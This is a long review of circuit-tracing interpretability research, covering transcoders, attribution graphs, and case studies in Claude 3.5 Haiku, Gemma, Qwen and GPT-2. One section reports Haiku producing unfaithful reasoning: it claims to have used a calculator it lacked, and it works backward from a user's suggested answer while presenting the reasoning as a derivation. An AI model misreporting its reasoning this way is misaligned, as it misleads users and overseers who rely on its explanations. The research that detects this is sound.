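Olah's proposed remedy uses the same idea during training. The Jacobian of a layer is a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original's. Comparing the full tables would take too much computation, so he compared how the two networks respond to small changes in random directions:

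penalty = average of ‖*J*(original) **v** − *J*(transcoder) **v**‖²

where **v** is a random vector. This eliminated the memorising feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doubts that a perfect match is even desirable in a real model. If neurons take part in several concepts at once, the Jacobian also contains small responses that are side effects of superposition, and a transcoder shouldn't copy those.

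Training for better graphs is difficult even with a less ambitious goal. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and got unstable, noisy results.

### Shortcuts across layers

Olah points out that an ordinary transcoder can diverge from the model only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the model's state after every layer. A CLT also has to match every MLP output, but its early features can write directly to late outputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that training favors CLTs that use these direct writes to replace several real steps with one. As in the earlier Copenhagen calculation, the sparsity penalty is lower for one feature that writes to many layers than for a separate feature in each layer.

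The researchers tested this on a hand-built network with four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either 1 or −1. It checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer has four neurons:

*e* = ReLU(*a* − *b* − 1), *f* = ReLU(*b* − *a* − 1)

*g* = ReLU(*c* − *d* − 1), *h* = ReLU(*d* − *c* − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which combines them:

*i* = ReLU(*e* + *f* + *g* + *h* − 1)

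If *a* and *c* are 1 and *b* and *d* are −1, then *e* and *g* are 1, *f* and *h* are 0, and *i* is 1. If only one pair differs, the four intermediate values add up to 1, and *i* is 0.

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any feature in the second layer. Of its eight live features in the first layer, four each detected one of the four inputs for which the answer is yes, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The CLT had replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network kept the second step.

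Suppose a researcher sets *e* to zero in the example above. In the original network, the intermediate values then add up to only 1, so *i* falls to 0. In the CLT, a first-layer feature writes the final answer directly, so the answer doesn't depend on *e* and stays at 1. A graph drawn from this CLT would contain no reconstruction errors and would have perfect replacement and completeness scores.

The Copenhagen prompt may be an example of this in a real model, since the CLT graph leaves out the exchange between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the per-layer graph shows. To test whether the exchange is real, one could suppress the Denmark features in an early layer of the original model and check whether later Copenhagen features weaken. If Copenhagen were only persisting through the layers, suppressing Denmark should leave those later features largely unaffected.

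CLTs trained on other real models seem to rely heavily on early features. In CLTs trained on GPT-2, the first layer had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, almost all of the contribution to the answer came from features in the first two layers of the CLT, but with per-layer transcoders it was spread across all layers. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base. Layer 3 is easy to reconstruct, but the CLT used 13.8 features there, nearly as many as in the hardest layers. Early features may be substituting for later ones, or they may represent concepts that really do persist through many layers.

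The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same answer. Gemma 2 2B completes a well-known passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". The CLT graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the passage. The per-layer graph also contained features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Setting these features to −0.7 times their value changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. So the model has general directions for verb forms that the CLT graph for this passage didn't show. However, nobody knows the true mechanism for the passage, and some of the intermediate steps in the per-layer graph may not exist in the model.

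One reader of an earlier version argued that a lack of faithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than 1 and −1. Lange, one of the researchers, agreed that the test would be useful but considers faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. Two systems can multiply correctly on every input, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and an explanation of one would still be wrong for the other. Another objection was that the licence example shows only one missing feature. Lange replied that the loss generally pushes CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, and that the team was working on more cases.

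The most direct remedy the researchers propose is to penalise a feature separately for each layer it writes to, which would remove the discount. A reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. Another option is to let features write only to the next few layers. This would also reduce the compute needed for training, but shortcuts within those layers would still be possible.

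The toy network shows that the incentive exists, but not how often CLTs take shortcuts in language models. A network with only 16 possible inputs is unusually easy to replace with a lookup table. In Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation experiments, CLTs and per-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the original model's response about equally well, and the errors of the largest per-layer transcoders grew slightly faster over several layers than those of CLTs. If shortcuts made CLTs much less faithful overall, CLTs would probably have done clearly worse in these experiments. But an average over many perturbations could easily miss the loss of one important intermediate step.

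### A mechanism that was already known

Getting the same graph from another team's CLT doesn't rule out shortcuts, because training may have favored them in both CLTs. Comparing the graph with a mechanism that researchers have studied by other means is a better check. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a year after 1711. Earlier work had identified neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it.

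Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features, of which about 79 were active per token. The CLT's replacement model agreed with GPT-2 on 59% of tokens. The researchers drew a graph for the 1711 sentence and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers. They then calculated how much each feature directly promotes or suppresses every possible answer for about 100 starting years.

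The graph led to relevant features, many of which started from the last digits of 1711 and fed into features at the final token, mostly in later layers. One feature is active just before later years, including one in Roman numerals, in passages full of dates. Another responds to larger numbers more generally, including prices and percentages. The researchers also unexpectedly found features for whether a number is odd or even.

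However, the features split the comparison differently from the neurons. For the neurons, the boundary between suppressed and promoted answers moves with the starting year. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promotes years above about 12 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Another feature is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes answers from about 10 to 30. Many such narrow features could together produce the comparison that individual neurons make over a wider range. This would fit the year-range features that Dunefsky and colleagues found in GPT-2 with ordinary transcoders.

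Some of the difference may come from the method. Goodfire selected features using one sentence, which favours features suited to 1711, while the earlier work combined results from many sentences. The calculation also covers only a feature's direct effect on the logits, so it would miss a comparison that depends on several features acting in sequence. The earlier account of the neurons is also only partial, so it is more useful for confirming that a CLT has found the right kind of computation than for checking whether the CLT has divided that computation correctly.

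## What traced prompts show about how models reach answers

Goodfire used the sentence about the war of 1711 to test circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Most published traces are of mechanisms that nobody had already worked out. The best-known ones are of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues traced that model with its largest CLT. They labelled and grouped the features before intervening on the model, so the results could not influence the labels.

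The researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They call these cases "existence proofs", meaning that a mechanism operates on certain prompts and may or may not operate on others. Suppose a team traces 100 prompts, understands 25 of the graphs, and finds an intermediate step in all 25. The model could be taking such a step on anywhere from 25% to 100% of the prompts, because the other 75 graphs don't show whether it did.

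The readable quarter is probably not a typical sample either. A computation with a few steps that people can name is easier to recognise in a graph than one that adds up hundreds of weak associations, so the published cases may make the model look more orderly than it is. In a less clear case, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku a description of a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and it suggested asking him about chest pain. That question is a good way to tell heart failure from acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. Features for both conditions were active, but the features for his symptoms had only weak edges to those for acute coronary syndrome, and the researchers could not tell whether the model had compared the two diagnoses.

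Replications by other groups help with this problem by showing whether a finding holds for other models and methods. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, published several replications and extensions. Arora and colleagues repeated one of the Haiku case studies using a model's own neurons and got similar results.

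### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to activate features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also have direct positive edges to the Austin features, which bypass Texas.

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, but the features that promote capitals in general hardly changed. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for "capital" weakened the features that promote capitals and left the Texas features mostly unchanged.

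The researchers then traced the same sentence with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found California features where the first graph had Texas features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with places that are not US states required stronger activations.

The swap is better evidence than suppression alone, because suppressing a feature can change an answer just by disrupting the model. After the swap, the researchers could predict the new answer from the state they had inserted. The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the model must be able to find a capital from its representation of the state.

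It is less clear how much the Texas step contributes when nobody intervenes. The swap pushed the Texas features to negative values, which never occur in normal use, and the direct link from Dallas alone might be enough to produce "Austin". Setting the Texas features to zero and checking whether the answer changes would test this, although features the CLT missed could still carry the same information. The label "Texas" is also approximate, since one feature in the group responds to law and government in Texas. That matters little for this prompt but might matter for others.

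The intermediate step seen in Haiku also appears in graphs for Gemma 2 2B, both for the Dallas prompt and for nearly all of the similar questions that Patel and colleagues tried. Earlier studies of two-step recall had more mixed results. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the intermediate step was not always present in those studies, and some errors seemed to occur because the intermediate fact emerged in layers too late for the model to use it.

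### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. To find out what the features at the equals sign respond to, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where each feature was active. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for certain last digits appears as a grid.

The graph has parallel paths for the size of the answer and its last digit. On the size path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. A third path estimates the size more precisely. Together, the approximate size and the last digit determine the answer, because 95 is the only number within 5 of 92 that ends in 5.

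Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs of digits "lookup table" features, and there is a mathematical reason for the model to need something like them. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), plus a constant that makes no difference here. Suppose a feature could detect in one step that a sum is 5. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

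[*g*(1) + *h*(4)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(3)] = [*g*(1) + *h*(3)] + [*g*(2) + *h*(4)]

If both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. The same argument applies to a neuron, so the model needs a step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum.

Interventions gave evidence that the paths are separate. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 with high confidence. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

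The evidence for two separable paths is much stronger than the evidence for any account of how the disrupted path produced an 8 or a 1. For example, if the model reached 98 by adding 9 to itself and keeping the 8 from 18, then suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into these particular numbers.

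Another possibility is that the lookup features are partly a product of the CLT. Work by Kantamneni and Tegmark suggests that language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, with numbers that share a last digit at the same position on one circle. The model could then add by combining positions, like turning the hands of several clocks. A CLT has to describe any such process with separate, mostly inactive features, so it might divide a smooth rotation into many small tables. Ameisen and colleagues accept that some of their periodic features may be artefacts of this kind. But other important features, such as those for sums that start with particular digits, don't fit the circular description. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons, also found many parallel heuristics. In all three accounts, the model handles size and remainders separately, so that part of the result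 holds whichever account is right.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described a different method from the one they had traced. It said that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They also traced the answer to the addition question exactly as they had asked it, in case the wording made a difference, and found the same types of feature as before. The graph contains a step that combines 6 and 9, but no carrying, and Haiku's description leaves out its estimate of the answer's size. The description probably differs from the method because the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, while training shaped its method of adding separately.

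The lookup features also respond to additions that aren't written with a plus sign. The feature for 6 and 9 was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The result of an addition can also be an intermediate step. On the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 directly promote "9", but they also combine with features for the type of expression to produce the correct answer, 27.

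### Rhyming couplets

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the second line.

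The features also affect the words leading up to the rhyme. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promote features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different transition that suited "habit".

To test when the features matter, the researchers suppressed those for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green" at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. They then activated the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

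When the researchers activated a feature for a word such as "rabbit" or "green", the model often ended its line with that word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the "green" feature led to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which builds towards its last word but no longer rhymes. A change of topic, like the one that made Claude 3 Sonnet write about the Golden Gate Bridge when its bridge feature was activated, could affect the wording of the whole line but wouldn't explain why the word so often comes last. Another line ended in "hare" after the researchers activated "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

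The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked the necessary features, or the model may not have chosen a word in advance. The result therefore doesn't establish that Haiku usually chooses words in advance when it writes poetry.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for the same behaviour in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and also causes it to write a context that suits that word or concept (backward planning). Being able to predict a future word from the model's activations is not enough, because this would also be possible for a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and does not need to plan.

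Their simplest task is to choose between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Its graphs contain features for "accountant" that are active before the model writes the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely where the models had been right, and multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the models had been wrong. Both changes had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

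Hanna and Ameisen considered two simpler explanations. One is that the direction for "accountant" resembles the direction for "an" and so promotes it without any intermediate step. But changing the planning features had a much weaker effect when they froze all the others. The other explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. This is less plausible for another of their tasks, in which the model completes "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1", and where they also found features for the answer that affected the verb before it.

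Couplets gave a different result. The researchers collected 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of them with a full rhyme. Its graphs show little sign that it has chosen a rhyming word by the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" cause attention heads to copy the final sound of the first line. This is close to the improvisation Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in the Haiku model.

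Hanna and Ameisen tested separately whether models choose a rhyme in advance (forward planning) and whether they write the line to lead up to it (backward planning). They first suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features influence a word many tokens later. The researchers then removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written after the switch, and had the models complete each while steering them towards the new rhyme. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the new line did not lead up to it any better than the original did. In the two largest models, a few features did seem to prepare short phrases, such as "in the night".

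Both abilities improved with model size, and Haiku is much larger than these models, so it may plan further ahead than they do. But the detailed evidence for backward planning in Haiku comes from one selected couplet, while the Qwen results come from many. Running the same test on a large sample of Haiku's couplets would make the comparison fairer.

Researchers can also study rhymes without transcoders. *What's the plan?* (2026) covers models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The steering direction is a difference in mean activations, for example between lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", taken at the newline or at the last word of the line. This method makes it easier to compare many models, but the main experiments target a whole family of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ing", and changing the family is weaker evidence of a plan than changing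 a particular word.

### Opposites in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features for smallness and features for opposites lead to features for largeness, and a separate set of features tracks the language and determines which word for "large" the model writes. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. The computations therefore overlap less than they appear to in the simplified diagrams.

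The researchers changed each part separately:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language.
- They replaced the features that detect the language of the prompt, and the model gave the same answer in the new language.

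Features from an English prompt also worked in French and Chinese, which is good evidence that the model shares them between languages. However, the synonym features had to be six times as active as on their original prompt, and the change generally took effect at about four times the original activity. The features for opposites also seem to produce "large" mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the graphs can't show because they treat attention weights as fixed.

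To check whether languages share features beyond this example, the researchers compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. They divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on at least one. The overlap was highest in the middle layers, and higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

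Two earlier studies, by Schut and colleagues and by Wendler and colleagues, found that internal representations are closest to English, so the shared features may be English ones, with the model translating into English and back. Lindsey and colleagues agree that English has a special role, but conclude that the representation is multilingual and that English is the default output. The shared features for "large" often promote the English word more directly than the French or Chinese word, which depends more on features specific to its language.

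A model that has never been trained on English can test the stronger claim that shared features depend on it. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained a small 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They compared it with models that also learned English, which made up 20% to 90% of their training data. For each CLT feature, they calculated

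*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

where each *p* is one language's share of the passages that activate the feature. They scaled the result to run from 0 to 1. With five languages, a feature active in only one scores 0, one active equally in two scores about 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, higher in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English had the same pattern, so shared features don't require English. A feature with a high score doesn't necessarily represent meaning, since a feature for digits could also be active in every language. The four-layer models did not show the pattern, and the researchers warn that results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

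Harrasse and colleagues also found features in late layers that were active on at least half of all tokens in one language. Replacing these with features for a second language made the right word in the second language much more likely, though making it the top choice usually took further changes. Their models still did worse in other languages than in English. For Arabic, one cause was that the tokenizer split words into many small tokens, which the first few layers had to recombine before they could represent the words' meaning.

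The middle layers also contain features specific to one language. In Llama 3.2 1B, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that most single-language features were in the middle and late layers, and that features shared by two to eight languages were distributed similarly. The rise that Harrasse and colleagues saw in the middle layers was in the same model. Both results can be right, because the first is a count of selected features and the second is an average over all features, weighted by how often each is active.

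### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Without a conversation format, Haiku completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it has no information about such a person. One would expect this from a model trained to predict text, since the most likely continuation is the name of a sport. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, however, Haiku responds with an apology and a statement that it can't find a record of him.

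The graph suggests that the model declines to answer by default in conversations. Features that are active whenever the model responds as an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. Features for unfamiliar names also help activate this group, and they seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppress both the "unfamiliar name" and "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

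Lindsey and colleagues tested this by changing the activity of the known-answer features. When they activated them for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, and in one case chess. When they suppressed them for Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The known-answer features may also explain some invented facts. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Several known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strongly suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. It also declined when asked about Josh Batson, one of the paper's researchers. When they activated the known-answer features, it invented a paper for him.

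On this account, the model answered the question about Karpathy's papers because it recognised his name. This doesn't explain why it chose that paper, but a famous paper in Karpathy's field was a plausible guess once the model had started to answer.

But familiarity may be only one of several influences on whether the model answers, and perhaps a small one. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, as the proposed mechanism suggests it might. The other interventions also needed much stronger activations than those on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues conclude they have identified only part of the mechanism. Ferrando and colleagues provide independent support for the role of familiarity. They used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and could also cause refusals and invented answers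 by steering them.

### Written reasoning that differs from the computation

Many models write out reasoning before answering, and this text can look like a record of how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples from Haiku. In the first, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph contained a path that computes the square root of 64, which matched the written reasoning.

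The other two examples required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, and the researchers think the model guessed. They can't be sure, because the graph may be missing part of the computation. For instance, the model might have used the fact that cosines of random numbers are often close to 1 or −1.

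In the last example, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. According to the graph, the model had worked backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also changed the suggested answer in the prompt. On the cosine problem, the model's reasoning always arrived at the new suggestion. On the square root problem, the model always found that the square root of 64 is 8, despite some second-guessing.

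This last test doesn't depend on the CLT, and it is strong evidence that the suggested answer determined the result. The graph adds an account of how. Neither the test nor the graph explains why the model used the suggestion. That probably depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to, so it doesn't appear in the graph.

The examples were also easier than a real audit would be, because the researchers had chosen the problems and had a clear idea of what they might find. To detect misleading reasoning in ordinary use, they would need to recognise it without knowing which step to suspect. Hanna and Ameisen did not attempt this with Qwen-3, since models of up to 14 billion parameters struggle with such complex tasks.

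### Images and larger open models

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to pictures in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. They used the conversation-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B, in which a separate network turns each picture into 256 vectors that the language model processes alongside the text. They trained a TopK transcoder for every layer on a mixture of text and pictures, with 48 features active at a time.

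Image features were harder to label than text features, because a feature that is active on part of a picture has no accompanying word. Yang and colleagues made heat maps showing where the image network attends for each of the 256 vectors, and people used these to interpret the features. Their cases include arithmetic in pictures, a hallucination about six fingers, and an association between Mars and the space shuttle. Features that combine appearance with meaning appeared only in the higher layers. Features for similar-looking things tended to be active together, which suggests that the language model keeps some visual information separate from verbal meaning.

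Their interventions are weaker evidence than those on Haiku, because they ran them on the replacement model rather than the original.

The lack of transcoders is the main limit on work with larger open models. Hanna and Ameisen describe their experiments, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, as the largest study of this kind on open models, and say such work is still rare above 8 billion. They also point out that some behaviours can't be traced back from a single token. A hidden goal, for instance, may affect a whole response without determining any one word. Researchers could instead find a direction in activation space that corresponds to the behaviour, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, and trace the features that contribute to it.

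## What the graphs leave out

The graphs leave out some of the most interesting steps in the Haiku case studies, including how the features for opposites lead to "large" and why the model used an answer that the user had suggested. Both probably depend on where attention heads attend, which the graphs treat as fixed. Each graph also covers only one prompt. It describes the model's computation using active features with one direction each, and some computations fit that description poorly.

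### When attention is the whole answer

An attention head compares queries with keys to determine where to attend, and its values carry the content. An attribution graph traces the content but leaves out the comparison.

On some prompts, the part that needs explaining is why attention heads attend to one token rather than another. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features on the first "Sally" to the output. The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than "visiting". Earlier studies of small attention-only models had already explained this behaviour, called induction, in which a head finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method could be seen as a step backwards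 here.

They had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but not to anything that explains how the model determined that option B, 1945, was right. They found many prompts on which this gap made the graphs essentially useless.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

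Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover the comparison. Let **x** be the residual stream vector at the current position and **y** the one at an earlier position. Before the softmax, a head's score for the earlier position is

score = **x**ᵀ*M***y**

where *M* combines the head's query and key matrices. A sparse autoencoder writes **x** as a sum of feature directions **d**ᵢ with activations *f*ᵢ, and **y** as a sum of directions **d**ⱼ with activations *g*ⱼ, each with a constant and an error left over. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

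score = sum over all pairs of *f*ᵢ*g*ⱼ(**d**ᵢᵀ*M***d**ⱼ) + terms with constants or errors

These terms, which Kamath and colleagues call QK attributions, add up exactly to the score. But with 100 active features at each position, a single score has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of features, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

A variant of the first prompt shows why pairs are useful. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". At the second "Mary", a feature for that name pairs with a feature on "Sue" for the token after "Mary". Separately, features for the names of aunts and uncles at the two positions pair with each other. With invented numbers, the contributions might be:

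| Feature at second "Mary" | With "token after Mary" | With "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 0 | 0.8 |

If the heads compared only one property, each entry in the table would be the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The entries for the mixed pairs would then have to be nonzero whenever both diagonal entries were large. Kamath and colleagues found no strong contributions from the mixed pairs, so the heads make at least two independent comparisons. The heads also tend to attend to names in general, because of the constant on the query side.

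A high score doesn't guarantee much attention, because the softmax makes positions compete for it. To explain why a head attended to "Sue", researchers may also need to know why its scores for other tokens were low. The method gives those scores too, including negative contributions, but researchers have to search them by hand for the ones that matter. Many models also change the comparison according to the distance between two tokens, and the features do not capture that distance.

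### Finding the heads that matter

Researchers also need to know which heads carry a given edge. Between two transcoder features several layers apart, information can pass through one head, through a chain of heads, or straight along the residual stream. With ten heads per layer and five layers, there are 11⁵, or 161,051, possible routes.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one head at a time, so they can calculate each head's share of the edge, called its head loading. But this loses one of the main advantages of transcoders, because the edges now also pass through the original MLPs and their strengths may hold only for that prompt. Two alternatives replaced or decomposed the attention layers instead, but errors built up from layer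 to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

These tools explain the model's completion of the "Aunt Sally" prompt in two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match features for first names with features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and copy the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, and copy "Sally".

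To test the second step, the researchers removed the features for names of aunts and uncles from "Sally", but only inside the query–key comparison of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to change 3 to 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they held the attention of the remaining heads constant, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

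The same approach confirmed an earlier guess about opposites. On the French prompt, a few attention heads carry the edges from "small" to "large", and features for opposites on the query side help determine where these heads attend. Suppressing those features in the query-key comparison made the model predict "petit" itself and synonyms such as "faible".

On the multiple-choice question, the heads attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Steering these features on the different options supported this account, but the account leaves open how the model identified 1945 as correct. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contribute, but beyond them error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

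### Heads that check a statement

Surprisingly, Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model responds to "Answer with yes or no. The color of a banana is yellow?" by recalling the colour of bananas and comparing it with "yellow". When they traced the answer "Yes", and the answer "No" to the same question about red, both led back to similar features on "banana". However, the edges for yellow were carried by one set of attention heads, which they call concordance heads, and the edges for red by another set, discordance heads. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, while "red" and "banana" does the opposite.

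An ordinary attribution graph would hide this difference because it adds all the heads together. Interventions support the account. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one, only on the query side of these heads, changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" took stronger steering, perhaps because a statement must pass several checks to count as correct, so failing any one of them is enough to make it wrong.

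The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23?", they pair the feature for "5" with a feature on "23" that represents numbers five apart. Again, there is no clear evidence that the model works out the sum first. Haiku adds two numbers differently when it has to supply the answer itself, so checking an answer and producing one may use different mechanisms. The evidence covers few prompts, though, and the researchers name heads by their role on the prompt they are studying. They do not expect a head to play only that role elsewhere.

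### Other ways to explain attention

Most of the 10,000 pairs behind a score may be irrelevant, and most scores may be too. Suppose a head gives three tokens scores of 6, 0 and −4. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.997, 0.002 and 0.00005. Lowering the last score to −10 leaves the weights almost the same. An ordinary dictionary trained to rebuild keys and queries would use features to represent such differences. The LessWrong post *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* therefore proposes training two dictionaries together, one for keys and one for queries, to reproduce the attention pattern. These query and key transcoders need to represent only the parts of the vectors that affect where the head attends.

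*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* presents a method for finding a few readable subspaces in which queries and keys align. In large language models, the method identifies subspaces for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model tracks which things belong together.

Public tools are only beginning to include any of this. The graphs for Qwen3-1.7B in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, are an early example. Draye and colleagues' library still keeps attention fixed, and they call attention attribution an important next step.

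### Connections that hold on every prompt

Even a graph that explained attention would describe only one prompt. To learn how features interact in general, researchers can study virtual weights, the fixed strengths of direct connections between features. For a cross-layer transcoder, the virtual weight from feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

*V* = (sum of the vectors that *s* writes before *t* reads) · **e**ₜ

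where **e**ₜ is the encoder vector of *t*. In principle, these weights would give a single wiring diagram for the whole replacement model, apart from connections through attention.

Interference is a problem because millions of features overlap in the residual stream. Nearly every pair therefore has some connection, and some of these connections are large by chance. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically have a dot product of about 0.02. But among 10 million random directions, the one closest to a given direction would have a dot product with it of about 0.1. A real connection with a weight of 0.05 would therefore be hard to distinguish from accidental ones.

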